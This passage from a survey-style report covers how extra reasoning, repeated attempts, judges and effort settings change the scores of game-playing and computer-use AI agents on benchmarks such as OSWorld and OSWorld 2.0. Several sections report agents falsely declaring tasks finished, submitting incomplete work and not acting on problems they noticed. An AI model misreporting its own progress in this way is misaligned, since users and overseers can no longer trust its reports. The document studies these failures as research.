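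On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When each step allowed enough time for 32,000 tokens, the planning agent alone did as well as AgileThinker, scoring 0.92 to AgileThinker's 0.90. When the time shrank to 4,000 tokens, the planning agent's score dropped to 0.05 and AgileThinker's to 0.58.

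When the planner, R1, had its reasoning cut off at a deadline, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive V3 agent, because the cut usually came before R1 had chosen an action. The reactive half of AgileThinker also needed enough time to use the plan. It did best with about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, and it did poorly with 500.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the test on a wall clock.

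| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The gains are large, but these games moved only once every six minutes, which is how long DeepSeek's service took to generate about 8,000 tokens. The models are also old, and AgileThinker uses more compute than either agent alone. The experiment shows that running two models in parallel can make slow plans useful, but a game that moves several times per second would leave even the reactive model too little time to respond.

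### Learning when to think

The optimum in the invented example depends on how long an opportunity lasts, which can change from moment to moment. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how long to plan at each decision. The planner is based on AlphaZero, not on a language model. AlphaZero is a program that masters board games by simulating possible continuations before it moves. More simulations usually lead to a better move, but they take longer.

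In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the network chooses whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. This choice takes almost no time because it needs only a single network pass. While the planner works, a fast policy supplies an action for every frame. The planner assumes the fast policy will act until the planner's own move takes effect, and it searches from the position the game will have reached by then.

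In Hex and Go, the board waits but each player has a limited stock of thinking time, as in speed chess.

| Game | Measure | Best fixed planning time | Learned planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | points | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | expected result, 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | expected result, 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

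In the first three games, the planner ran 32 simulations per frame whatever the network chose, so the gain came from better timing rather than more compute. The best fixed setting was three frames in Pac-Man and Tetris but one in Snake. Choosing at random did worse than any fixed setting.

The network learned to vary its planning time sensibly. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was near and planned for four frames when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it hardly planned on a nearly empty board, where most placements are safe, and planned longer on a crowded one. An agent in danger may therefore need to plan less or more, depending on whether it still has time to act on the plan.

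Muppidi and colleagues also ran the game and the planner on separate graphics cards at 8 to 12 frames per second. The scores stayed close to those in simulation, with no retraining. But the method relies on an exact simulator of the game and a predictable planning time. A language model that operates a screen usually has neither, and nobody can predict exactly how many tokens it will need.

### Doing the slow reasoning between games

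A third approach moves the slow reasoning to times when the agent is not acting. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement), in *The World Won't Wait*. Between games, a strong, slow model studies a fast model's failures and writes instructions for it. The fast model then acts alone during play.

They tested it on RealtimeBench, a different benchmark from Tang and colleagues' almost identically named one. Its 180 tasks come from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The agents read text descriptions and choose among legal actions, so the tasks don't test vision or pointing. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress toward a target, not the share of completed games.

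The fast model, Jev, responded in 0.52 seconds on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort took 19 seconds. Sol did better than Jev in five of the six types of game when the games were paused, but when they were running, Sol scored 1.51 and Jev scored 13.51.

A response that takes less than a second can still come too late. In one game of Snake, an agent decided to turn left, which was safe at that moment. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had therefore advanced one square before the turn took effect, and the turn led to its death.

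TORSI improves Jev's instructions in rounds:

1. Jev plays practice games in real time, and the harness records its decisions, delays and results.
2. Sol examines the failures, returns to saved positions and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed.
3. Sol writes draft instructions, and Jev tries them at full speed so that Sol can revise them.
4. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of games.

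One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before trying to jump again. Jev can follow such a rule immediately, without repeating the reasoning behind it.

Two rounds raised Jev's average score on new test games from 13.51 to 24.19. Scores improved in all six types of game, including Snake (from 14.98 to 26.59) and Mario (from 21.78 to 25.02). The whole process cost about $24 in model fees.

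Practice by both models seems to have been essential. After one round, the full method scored 19.35. Jev scored 13.08 with instructions based only on recorded failures, slightly less than at the start. It scored 14.14 when only Sol practiced and 13.07 when only Jev practiced. Pan and colleagues did not give these versions equal amounts of practice, so part of the difference may come from the extra compute.

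The instructions also helped models that had no part in writing them. StartLux 4B, another fast decision model, rose from 12.22 to 25.05. Its larger version, StartLux 27B, rose from 16.62 to 20.43 but got worse at Tetris and at Temple, a running game. All these tests used the same six types of game, so they don't show whether the instructions would help in an unfamiliar type.

Like the learned planning times, TORSI depends on practice. Sol must be able to restore saved positions and try alternatives without consequences, which is easy in a game but often impossible with a robot or a live website. The final scores also remain low on a scale where 100 is a demanding but finite target. Instructions can carry over general lessons, but they can't cover every new situation, and Jev still has only half a second to find an answer.

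## Running several attempts and choosing one

TORSI depends on saved positions because Sol has to return to the moment of a failure and try something else. A saved starting point also lets an agent attempt the same task several times and submit only the best result. Ten attempts use about ten times as much compute as one, and they help only if at least one succeeds and the chooser can identify it.

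### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.3, coverage over k = 10 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, so an agent that usually fails would almost always succeed at least once.

That calculation uses the same p for every task. Suppose instead that p is 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but coverage over ten attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.50, and more attempts can't raise it above 0.50. A perceptual error shared by every attempt can have this effect, because repetition helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. For example, if the harness shrinks every screenshot until a minus sign disappears, all ten attempts will read the number as positive.

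The user also needs one result and not ten. Let s be the chance that the chooser picks a successful attempt when one exists. Then

success = coverage × s

With s = 0.6, coverage of 0.97 gives a success rate of 0.58. Choosing at random would give s = 0.3/0.97 ≈ 0.31 and a success rate of 0.3, the same as for a single attempt. If s is lower than that, ten attempts give a lower success rate than one. This can happen with majority voting, which picks a wrong answer if seven of ten runs agree on it.

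### Judging a recording of a screen

Most desktop tasks have no check comparable to a proof checker for formal proofs or a test suite for programs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes recordings of computer use as long, visually rich and ambiguous, so they take a lot of work to label, even for people. An agent can do everything right and fail because a website is down, or reach the goal by a valid route that nobody expected. The paper therefore recommends scoring the process and the outcome separately.

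It also introduces a benchmark for automatic judges, which measures their agreement with people by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a judge and a person each approve 90% of runs at random, they agree 82% of the time. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44.

Sometimes the recording doesn't show whether an attempt succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from OSWorld in which an agent had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" mode. The screenshots near the end showed only an ordinary desktop, so more reasoning over them could not have settled the question. A second agent, acting as the judge, had to click on the screen and run several shell commands to confirm that the first had failed.

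### Ten runs per task on OSWorld

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated attempts on 361 OSWorld tasks, mostly with models from 2025. Their method first turns each run into a short narrative. For every action, a model compares the screenshot before it with one taken three seconds after it and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, the software marks the pointer's position and adds an enlarged crop around it. A judge model then reads all the narratives together, along with each run's first and last screenshots, and picks one run.

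Choosing one of ten runs per task raised GPT-5's success rate by 7.3 points, from an average of 62.6% for a single run to 69.9%. The same method raised GPT-5 Mini's rate by 10.4 points, from 49.8% to 60.2%, which is still below the average for a single GPT-5 run. Choosing from five runs each of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a success rate of 72.6%, just above the recorded human rate of 72.36%.

Single runs have since passed these scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at low effort in single runs, though on a selection of 50 tasks.

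A smaller test with four runs per task compares coverage with the success rate after selection.

| Source of the four runs | Coverage | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| Four models, one run each | 80.5% | 68.4% |

If GPT-5 had an independent 62.6% chance of solving each task on every run, its coverage over four runs would be 98%. Its actual coverage was 74.7%, so its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Mixing two models raised coverage because they failed on partly different tasks. Mixing all four models gave the highest coverage but a lower success rate than the best pair, because the judge had more bad runs to reject.

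In the ten-run test with GPT-5, the judge's choice could affect the result on only 159 tasks, where some runs succeeded and others failed. The published scores imply that all ten runs succeeded on about 128 of the other tasks and all ten failed on about 74. On the 159 mixed tasks, a random choice would have picked a successful run about 62% of the time, and the judge picked one 78.4% of the time. The judge therefore got roughly 26 more tasks right than random choice would have, a difference of more than four standard errors.

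OSWorld's scoring scripts accept only one predefined solution per task, so they can reject valid work. When people reviewed the 35 choices the scripts had marked wrong, they found only 12 real mistakes, which raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. However, they reviewed only the rejected choices, so the review could only raise the accuracy.

Eight of the 12 mistakes came from errors in the narratives. In a photo-editing task, the screen showed a setting of −17.0, but the narrative recorded it as 17.0. Zooming in doesn't reliably prevent such errors, and a judge that misreads the screen can pass over a successful attempt. The other four mistakes came from runs that mixed code with clicking. In one run of a spreadsheet task, the agent hid the right rows with code and stopped. In another, the agent didn't notice that its code had worked, tried again by hand, and failed. The judge chose the failed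 run, whose narrative described more activity.

### What makes a better chooser

Judging worked much better when the judge compared the runs with each other. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted an older judge to score each run separately from 1 to 5, then took the highest-scoring run. With ten GPT-5 Mini runs per task, this method reached 50.4%, hardly more than the runs' average of 49.8%. The judge that read all the narratives together reached 60.2%. A version that compared screenshots without narratives reached 56.0%, but it could fit only about five screenshots per run.

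A stronger model also chose better from the same attempts. Ten runs of Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. Selection raised this to 40.9% when Qwen wrote and judged the narratives, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. Using some compute for a better judge may therefore help more than using it all for extra runs.

Selection is cheap compared with the runs. A GPT-5 run cost $0.72 on average, while writing narratives cost $0.11 and the final comparison cost $0.03. Ten runs with selection cost about $7.30 to $8.30 per task, depending on whether the $0.11 covers one narrative or all ten. The whole benchmark cost between $2,650 and $3,000, compared with $260 for a single pass. GPT-5 gained 7.3 points, or about 2 points per doubling of cost. Waiting time increases less than cost because the runs can proceed in parallel. An average run took 15 minutes, and selection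 added about 11.

Each run also needs enough steps to finish. At small total budgets, giving all the steps to one agent worked best. Four runs sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points more than one run of 100 steps, and ten runs sharing 1,000 steps scored 6.38 points more.

### Choosing at every step

An agent can also choose among actions instead of whole runs, which takes less compute. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a planning model propose several actions at each step and a judge model pick one before the agent acted. A separate model then found the coordinates for any click. With eight proposals per step, success on OSWorld rose from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100. Each gain amounts to seven or eight of the benchmark's 369 tasks, so neither is strong evidence alone. The method also helped a smaller agent, which did better with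 32 proposals and 15 steps than with one proposal and 100 steps.

The judge in this method sees the same screen and history as the agent. It can catch a badly chosen action, but it can't see what any proposed action would lead to. A judge of whole runs can compare their results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add that choosing step by step commits the agent to its current plan, even if an easier route exists.

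Extra deliberation is also wasted on steps with an obvious answer, and it can do damage. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* uses an arbiter, a model call that reasons over the proposed actions and picks one instead of counting votes. Runs in which the arbiter overruled a clear vote winner at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rest. Part of this gap may arise because long runs give the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote and may also be harder.

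To decide when to call the arbiter, the researchers measured disagreement in two ways. If pₜ(a) is the share of proposals for action a at step t, the entropy and the margin are

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(a) log pₜ(a)

Δₜ = pₜ(most popular) − pₜ(runner-up)

Five identical proposals give an entropy of 0 and a margin of 1. A 3–2 split gives an entropy of 0.67 and a margin of 0.2. A 2–1–1–1 split has the same margin but a higher entropy, 1.33. The agent follows the vote when disagreement is low and calls the arbiter when disagreement passes a threshold. It called the arbiter on roughly 40% to 60% of steps.

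| Method | WebArena, 165 tasks | Tokens per task | Real websites, 300 tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Arbiter only when votes disagree | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

Compared with one proposal per step, using the arbiter selectively gained about 4 points per doubling of tokens on both sets of tasks. These results use the best threshold and the better measure of disagreement on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over the thresholds tested, the WebArena score was 45.6%. The advantage over voting is less than two standard errors on WebArena but more than three on real websites. The agent read the pages as cleaned-up code, not images, so the experiment doesn't show whether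 agreement is a useful signal when all the proposals rest on the same misread screen.

### Where longer and repeated runs stop helping

Li and colleagues, who found that forcing agents to keep working helps only up to a point, also tested repeated runs with five models from 2025. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, uses tasks that involve text and tools, and gives the agent the same large set of tools for every task.

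In the longer runs, the best history length depended on the model and the task. DeepSeek-R1's score on tool use rose from 36.2% with a history of 64,000 tokens to 47.7% with 112,000, then fell to 43.3% with 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% at 64,000 tokens to 33.8% at 80,000 and 30.3% at 128,000. On programming, Qwen3-235B peaked at 27.7% with 96,000 tokens and fell to 18.4% with 128,000. Scores still declined when the agent summarized its history before each new turn.

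Repeated runs raised coverage in every field, but much of the benefit disappeared when the model had to choose one run. It chose by comparing two runs at a time and keeping the one it judged better. Each figure in the table is an average over the five models.

| Field | One run | Coverage of four runs | Run chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Programming | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% |
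| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% |
| Tool use (some partial credit) | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% |

The models achieved almost two thirds of the possible gain on programming, about half on search and less than a quarter on reasoning. On tool use, four runs used four times as much compute as one and brought no improvement on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 had at least one successful run on 80.9% of tool-use tasks but chose a successful run on only 56.0%, which is worse than the 60.1% success rate of a single run.

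Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge did not solve the problem. It generally did worse than the models did when judging their own runs, and it sometimes rejected a correct run even when that was the only one to assess. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own way of working more easily. On OSWorld, by contrast, GPT-5 chose better among Qwen's runs than Qwen did, but it was comparing narratives there. In additional tests with 8 and 16 runs, coverage kept rising and the gap remained.

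Other kinds of evidence may help to choose between attempts. *TRACE* (2026) describes a small program for search agents that links runs by the documents they found in common and picks one of the existing answers. The program consistently beat voting across several benchmarks. Desktop runs seldom leave a comparable record of sources.

### Actions that the agent can't undo

All of these methods for whole runs need several identical starting points. Researchers get them by copying a virtual machine, but a user's live desktop has only one state, and parallel attempts would interfere with each other. Copying the desktop isn't enough if the task involves a shared account, because ten attempts to email a customer would send ten emails. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list email, cloud storage and shopping carts among the cases where separate copies can still affect one another.

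If the machine can be copied, an agent can test several actions in the middle of a run before choosing one. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a setup that copies the machine's memory and disk once for each proposed action. Each copy carries out its action and may continue for a few more steps. A judge compares the results, and the real machine then performs only the first action from the best copy. With four copies and three steps in each, the agent would take up to twelve trial steps for each real one.

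A world model makes the copies unnecessary by predicting what an action would do. The paper's main finding is that such predictions add little when the agent already has a tutorial for the task. An agent without a tutorial may benefit more, but its predictions are only as accurate as its information about the hidden state.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* uses read-only inspections to get that information safely. For each imagined action, the simulating model can make up to six inspections, such as looking up a record or listing a folder. It can also run short programs to compute the action's exact result, such as the text of a document after a replacement. The agent can then simulate several complete plans, pick the most promising and execute only that one.

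Choosing each query based on the last answer can greatly reduce the number of reads. A customer record might point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception. If the chain has D lookups and each could lead to K places, the simulator needs at most D + 1 reads by following the chain. A system that must choose all its reads in advance may need on the order of Kᴰ. For three lookups with ten possibilities each, that is at most 4 reads compared with roughly 1,000.

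The tests covered customer service, everyday apps and office work, with three models. Average success rose from 48.2% with one simulated plan to 67.0% with the best of 16. When the simulator had to predict each result in a single pass from a fixed description, success rose only from 13.2% to 22.8%. The gains varied widely. With 16 plans, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 89.5% of the retail tasks but on only 23.2% of the office tasks that involved three applications. Running the plans in real copies still worked better than simulating them, although averaging over several predictions for each action narrowed the gap.

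These agents worked through tools and files, which makes it easy to separate reading from writing. Many desktop programs don't separate the two. Opening an email, for example, can mark it as read. A robot can view a glass from several angles without moving it, but it can't look up how the glass will slide when pushed. If it breaks the glass on the first attempt, it can't try again with that glass.

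## What more effort buys on desktop tasks

Most desktop programs wait for the user, so the screen usually doesn't change while an agent reasons over a screenshot. The agent still has to read the screen, remember what it has done and click in the right place. Desktop tasks therefore combine most of the difficulties described in the earlier sections, but with little time pressure.

### Short tasks and long ones

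The OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks, such as tidying a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. Models have passed the human success rate of 72.36%. Aggarwal and colleagues list four models with reported success rates between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer, and each involves an average of 2.4 applications or services. Scripts do most of the checking, and a model's judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. Two annotators worked through every task from start to finish, which also provided the human times. In ten tasks, new information arrives midway, and in six, something on the screen keeps moving.

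In June 2026, agents completed a much smaller share of long desktop tasks than of short ones. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. But short tasks could be hard too. Five models averaged more than 70% partial credit on only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour. In one task, a pop-up drifts across a travel website, and by the time the agent clicks, the close button has moved.

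### The same model on both benchmarks

Aggarwal and colleagues ran models at several effort settings on identical virtual machines in September 2026. To save money, they used only some of each benchmark's tasks. For OSWorld, they first removed 74 tasks that might depend on live websites, then chose 50 of the remaining 295 so that the scores of nine earlier agents followed the same pattern as on the full set. When they chose tasks without using one agent's scores, that agent's score on the 50 tasks differed from its full score by 2.2 points on average. For OSWorld 2.0, they chose 52 of 63 tasks.

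All scores from this test are partial credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded very differently to effort on the two benchmarks:

| Effort | OSWorld: score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0: score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 1,387 s | $1.88 |
| medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 2,052 s | $2.92 |
| high | 87.6% | 348 s | $0.35 | 60.2% | 3,059 s | $5.02 |

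On the short tasks, medium effort doubled the time and cost without improving results. The drop at high effort was two tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance.

On the long tasks, medium effort raised the score by 24.6 points and took about 50% more time and money. The gain is probably real, since the standard error of this difference would be at most about 9.5 points even if the two settings had used separate sets of tasks. High effort increased time by another 49% and cost by another 72%, but added almost nothing to the score.

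At medium effort, the model made 170 calls per task instead of 129, and wrote about 290 tokens per call instead of 150. It therefore looked at more screens and thought longer about each one, and the test can't show how much of the gain came from each.

### GPT-6 Astra on four benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on OSWorld 2.0. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested it on MyPCBench (tasks on a fictional person's computer, with that person's accounts and files) and CUA-World (long tasks in professional software). Vision-language models grade the recorded runs on these two benchmarks. Each table cell gives the average score, time and cost per task.

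| Effort | OSWorld (50 tasks) | OSWorld 2.0 (52) | MyPCBench (38) | CUA-World (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 90.8%, 90 s, $0.53 | 68.2%, 904 s, $6.34 | 89.9%, 514 s, $4.57 | 90.3%, 807 s, $9.29 |
| medium | 89.6%, 90 s, $0.60 | 67.2%, 828 s, $6.52 | 88.3%, 495 s, $4.33 | 86.7%, 810 s, $8.42 |
| high | 89.6%, 101 s, $0.64 | 75.0%, 914 s, $7.39 | 88.6%, 568 s, $4.81 | 94.2%, 1,108 s, $11.11 |
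| xhigh | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.71 | 76.9%, 1,237 s, $8.18 | 93.6%, 619 s, $4.81 | 93.0%, 1,515 s, $15.06 |

The clearest sign that more effort helps is on OSWorld 2.0, where both of the higher settings beat both of the lower ones. High effort scored 7.8 points higher than medium, took 10% more time and cost 13% more. Each setting was run only once, and the standard error of that gain could be as large as 9 points if the scores were independent. It is probably smaller because both settings were tested on the same tasks, but the gain is still less certain than Gemini's.

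On MyPCBench and CUA-World, the differences between settings could be due to chance. A single score near 90% has a standard error of up to about 5 points on 38 tasks and 6 points on 26.

Astra has almost no room left to improve on OSWorld. In five runs at low effort, it fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks every time and two more in four of the five runs. It never fully completed the other six. Taking its best result on each task across the five runs would raise its score only from 90.8% to 91.6%. Astra at xhigh, Claude Opus 5 at high and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and medium also score 91.6%.

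The scoring scripts for some of the remaining tasks may reject valid work, a fault that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found elsewhere in OSWorld. The limit also isn't absolute, since Astra fully completed at least one of the six tasks in one of five runs in a separate test with faster screenshots.

An agent can earn high partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 without finishing most tasks. Astra fully completed 13 of the 52 tasks at every one of its four effort settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only five at every one of its three. On Astra's 13 tasks, extra effort couldn't improve the result, but the average time rose from 792 seconds at low effort to 1,132 at xhigh, and the number of actions from 147 to 223. If a user chooses a high setting for a mixed set of tasks, the agent spends extra time and actions on the ones it could already do at low effort.

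### Why a slower thinker can finish sooner

Models that were further from the limit on OSWorld usually gained a lot from effort.

| Model | Effort | Score on OSWorld | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | low → high | 33.6% → 59.6% | 492 → 337 s | $1.40 → $0.81 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | minimal → xhigh | 61.6% → 77.6% | 264 → 612 s | $0.08 → $0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct connection | low → high | 61.8% → 81.6% | 74 → 161 s | $0.01 → $0.03 |
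| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → xhigh | 65.8% → 81.6% | 100 → 108 s | $0.32 → $0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 73.6% → 89.6% | 150 → 444 s | $0.17 → $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low → high | 75.8% → 89.6% | 129 → 141 s | $0.29 → $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | low → high | 87.6% → 91.6% | 86 → 136 s | $0.39 → $0.66 |

Most models that scored below 80% at their lowest setting gained between 12 and 26 points at their highest setting. Among the exceptions, GLM-5V Turbo lost 4 points and MiniMax M3 lost 6 when the researchers switched reasoning on, and GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 2 points in Codex. The four models that started above 87% changed by 4 points or less.

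Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took less than 10% longer at the higher setting, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished sooner. Suppose a run makes n model calls. Each call has an overhead of h seconds for sending the prompt, carrying out the action and taking a screenshot, and the model writes w tokens at v tokens per second. The run then takes

T = n · (h + w/v)

At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made 56.0 calls in 492 seconds, or one every 8.8 seconds, and wrote 29 tokens per call. Writing those tokens takes only 0.3 seconds at 100 tokens per second, so h is about 8.5. At medium effort, it wrote 127 tokens per call, which would add about one second to each call. Medium effort therefore saves time if it reduces the number of calls by more than a tenth. It reduced them by 42%, which explains the shorter runs described in the first section.

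Many of the calls at low effort took no action on the desktop. The model averaged 56.0 calls per task but sent only 39.5 batches of actions, so an average of at least 16 calls per task contained no action. At medium effort, the difference between calls and batches was only about four.

The same formula explains why it helps to send several actions at once. At low effort, Astra carried out 19 actions per OSWorld task in six batches. At xhigh effort, when Aggarwal and colleagues made it take a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6%, but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Planning several actions from one screenshot works well when the screen changes only in response to the agent.

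The standard software waits about two seconds after each action before it takes a screenshot. Removing that pause made the computer respond faster but raised Astra's average time per task from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds and its cost from $0.53 to $0.91. Some screenshots came too early to show the result of an action, as in the "Save As" example, so the agent had to wait or look again.

Errors in the harness can also waste effort. Before the main tests, Aggarwal and colleagues found that one harness turned Gemini's instruction to scroll down five clicks into a scroll up of 600. Some widely used control software typed ">" when the agent's instruction was to type "<". The researchers corrected these faults, but an agent in an uncorrected system would have to detect them from its screenshots. Older scores may therefore underestimate some models.

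### More screenshots and more steps for small models

Small models that run on a user's own hardware show a less favorable pattern. Lee and Choi tested four open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agents saw only screenshots.

Including a few earlier screenshots in the prompt helped a great deal. With none, the models succeeded on about 18% of tasks on average. In one run, the agent kept clicking on the same menu items because it couldn't detect that it had already clicked them. One earlier screenshot raised success to more than 25%, four raised it to 28.56%, and eight raised it to 27.16%. The drop from four to eight could be chance, but the extra screenshots used more tokens without a visible benefit.

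These models also gained little from a higher step limit. When the limit rose from 15 to 100, the two Qwen models improved somewhat up to 50 steps, and the others hardly at all. Lee and Choi found that with a higher limit, fewer of the larger Qwen model's runs stalled until they ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete. Longer screenshot histories caused the same shift.

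A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of runs are off track when they reach the limit of 15 steps. If such a run continues, the agent has a 0.5% chance at each step of getting back on track and succeeding, and a 5% chance of declaring success anyway. The share of these runs that eventually succeed is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05) ≈ 9%

Even with no step limit, the overall success rate would rise by only 0.4 × 9% ≈ 3.6 points. In the other 91% of stalled runs, the agent would falsely claim to have finished. To benefit much from extra steps, the agent must get better at recovering or be slower to declare that it has finished.

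*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing more steps made similarly little difference in data science. In its 275 tasks, an agent must fetch data, analyze it and produce files or charts on a real desktop. When the step limit rose from 15 to 30 and then 50, the success rate of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose from 24.54% to 25.45% and then 25.81%, a total gain of three or four tasks.

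The 15-step limit seems to hold GPT-4o back less than its grounding errors, such as clicking in the wrong place. The model used up all its steps in 94% of the runs that the researchers analyzed for recovery, but it recovered from an error in less than 2% of them. They attributed 80% of its failures to grounding. Giving the model a text list of the elements on the screen raised its success rate from 19.34% to 24.54%, about four times the gain from 35 extra steps.

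Rahman and colleagues ran the comparison only with GPT-4o, so we don't know how a stronger model would respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.70% on the same benchmark, compared with 85.09% for three people, and needed an average of 10.9 steps when it succeeded. A limit of 15 steps leaves it little room for a longer task or a second try, so it might gain more from a higher limit.

### Claiming to be finished

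Failed runs aren't usually short of compute. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* reports that the failed runs of two small models took 2.8 and 2.5 times as many steps as their successful ones. The agents repeated themselves much more in the failed runs, but a sizable share of these runs ended with the agent declaring the task done. In such cases, each action can look reasonable even though the agent went wrong much earlier, for example by changing the wrong setting.

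The paper proposes a way to spend compute only where it may help. A small model operates the computer, and two even smaller programs read its recent reasoning and actions. The first hands control to a large model when it finds signs that the agent is stuck. The second marks a checkpoint when the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. A large model then compares the latest screenshot with one from the previous checkpoint, and takes over if the work has gone wrong. This succeeded about as often as using the large model at every step, and cut costs by up to 74.6% and waiting time by up to 45.8%.

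Larger models also submit work too early. In the expense task from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent read the rules for account codes, compared the claim with bank records and submitted the report. Some fields could still be wrong and some documents missing. In the paper's breakdown of agent activity, recovering from and repairing errors made up less than 7% for every model. Several agents noticed a problem but did not change their plan.

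More reasoning may therefore help most when it leads the agent to check its result again. A simple reminder to do so helped Shen and colleagues' small web agent. On a desktop, the agent may also have to open the saved file or submitted form, because the last screenshot often doesn't show whether everything in the file or form is right.

Stopping early can also undo the benefit of choosing well at each step. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 agents on 696 recorded phone tasks, checking whether each chose the recorded action at each screen. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B chose correctly on 63.0% of screens and Qwen3-VL-4B on 53.1%, but they got the whole sequence right about equally often (11.3% and 11.9%). OS-Atlas-Pro-7B tended to fail at critical points, for example by declaring the task finished too soon.

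### Ceilings, weak models and real lack of return

Wu and colleagues also measured how many tokens each agent used, counting each output token as three input tokens. They found no clear relationship between token use and the share of correct steps. For example, AgentCPM-GUI-8B used the second-fewest tokens and had the highest share, 84.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B was among the agents that used the most tokens and reached only 48.0%.

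Like other comparisons between different models, this one is weak evidence about the value of extra reasoning. The recorded screens also don't respond to the agent's choices, so thinking longer can't spare the agent a failed click and several attempts to fix it.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and wrote 224,000 tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and wrote 37,000. The difference in completion rates could come from the extra tokens, the model, or both. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It took only 95 steps on average under the 500-step limit, so most of its runs would have ended the same way under any of the three.

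A flat curve for one model at several effort settings is more informative, but interpreting it requires other results on the same tasks. On the OSWorld selection, the flat scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash reflect a ceiling, since the best agents all score 91.6% and Gemini improves greatly with more effort on harder tasks.

At the other extreme, GLM-5V Turbo scored 1.5% on the OSWorld 2.0 selection both with and without reasoning, and MiniMax M3 scored 4.1% with reasoning and 3.2% without. Stronger agents scored much higher, so these models probably lack skills that the tasks require. The same seems true of GPT-4o and the small local models, whose scores stayed flat as the step limit rose. They had time to continue but seldom used it to recover. Extra effort can still help an agent with a low score. Kimi K3 rose from 19.2% at low effort to 28.5% at maximum on OSWorld 2.0, for 2.7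 times the cost.

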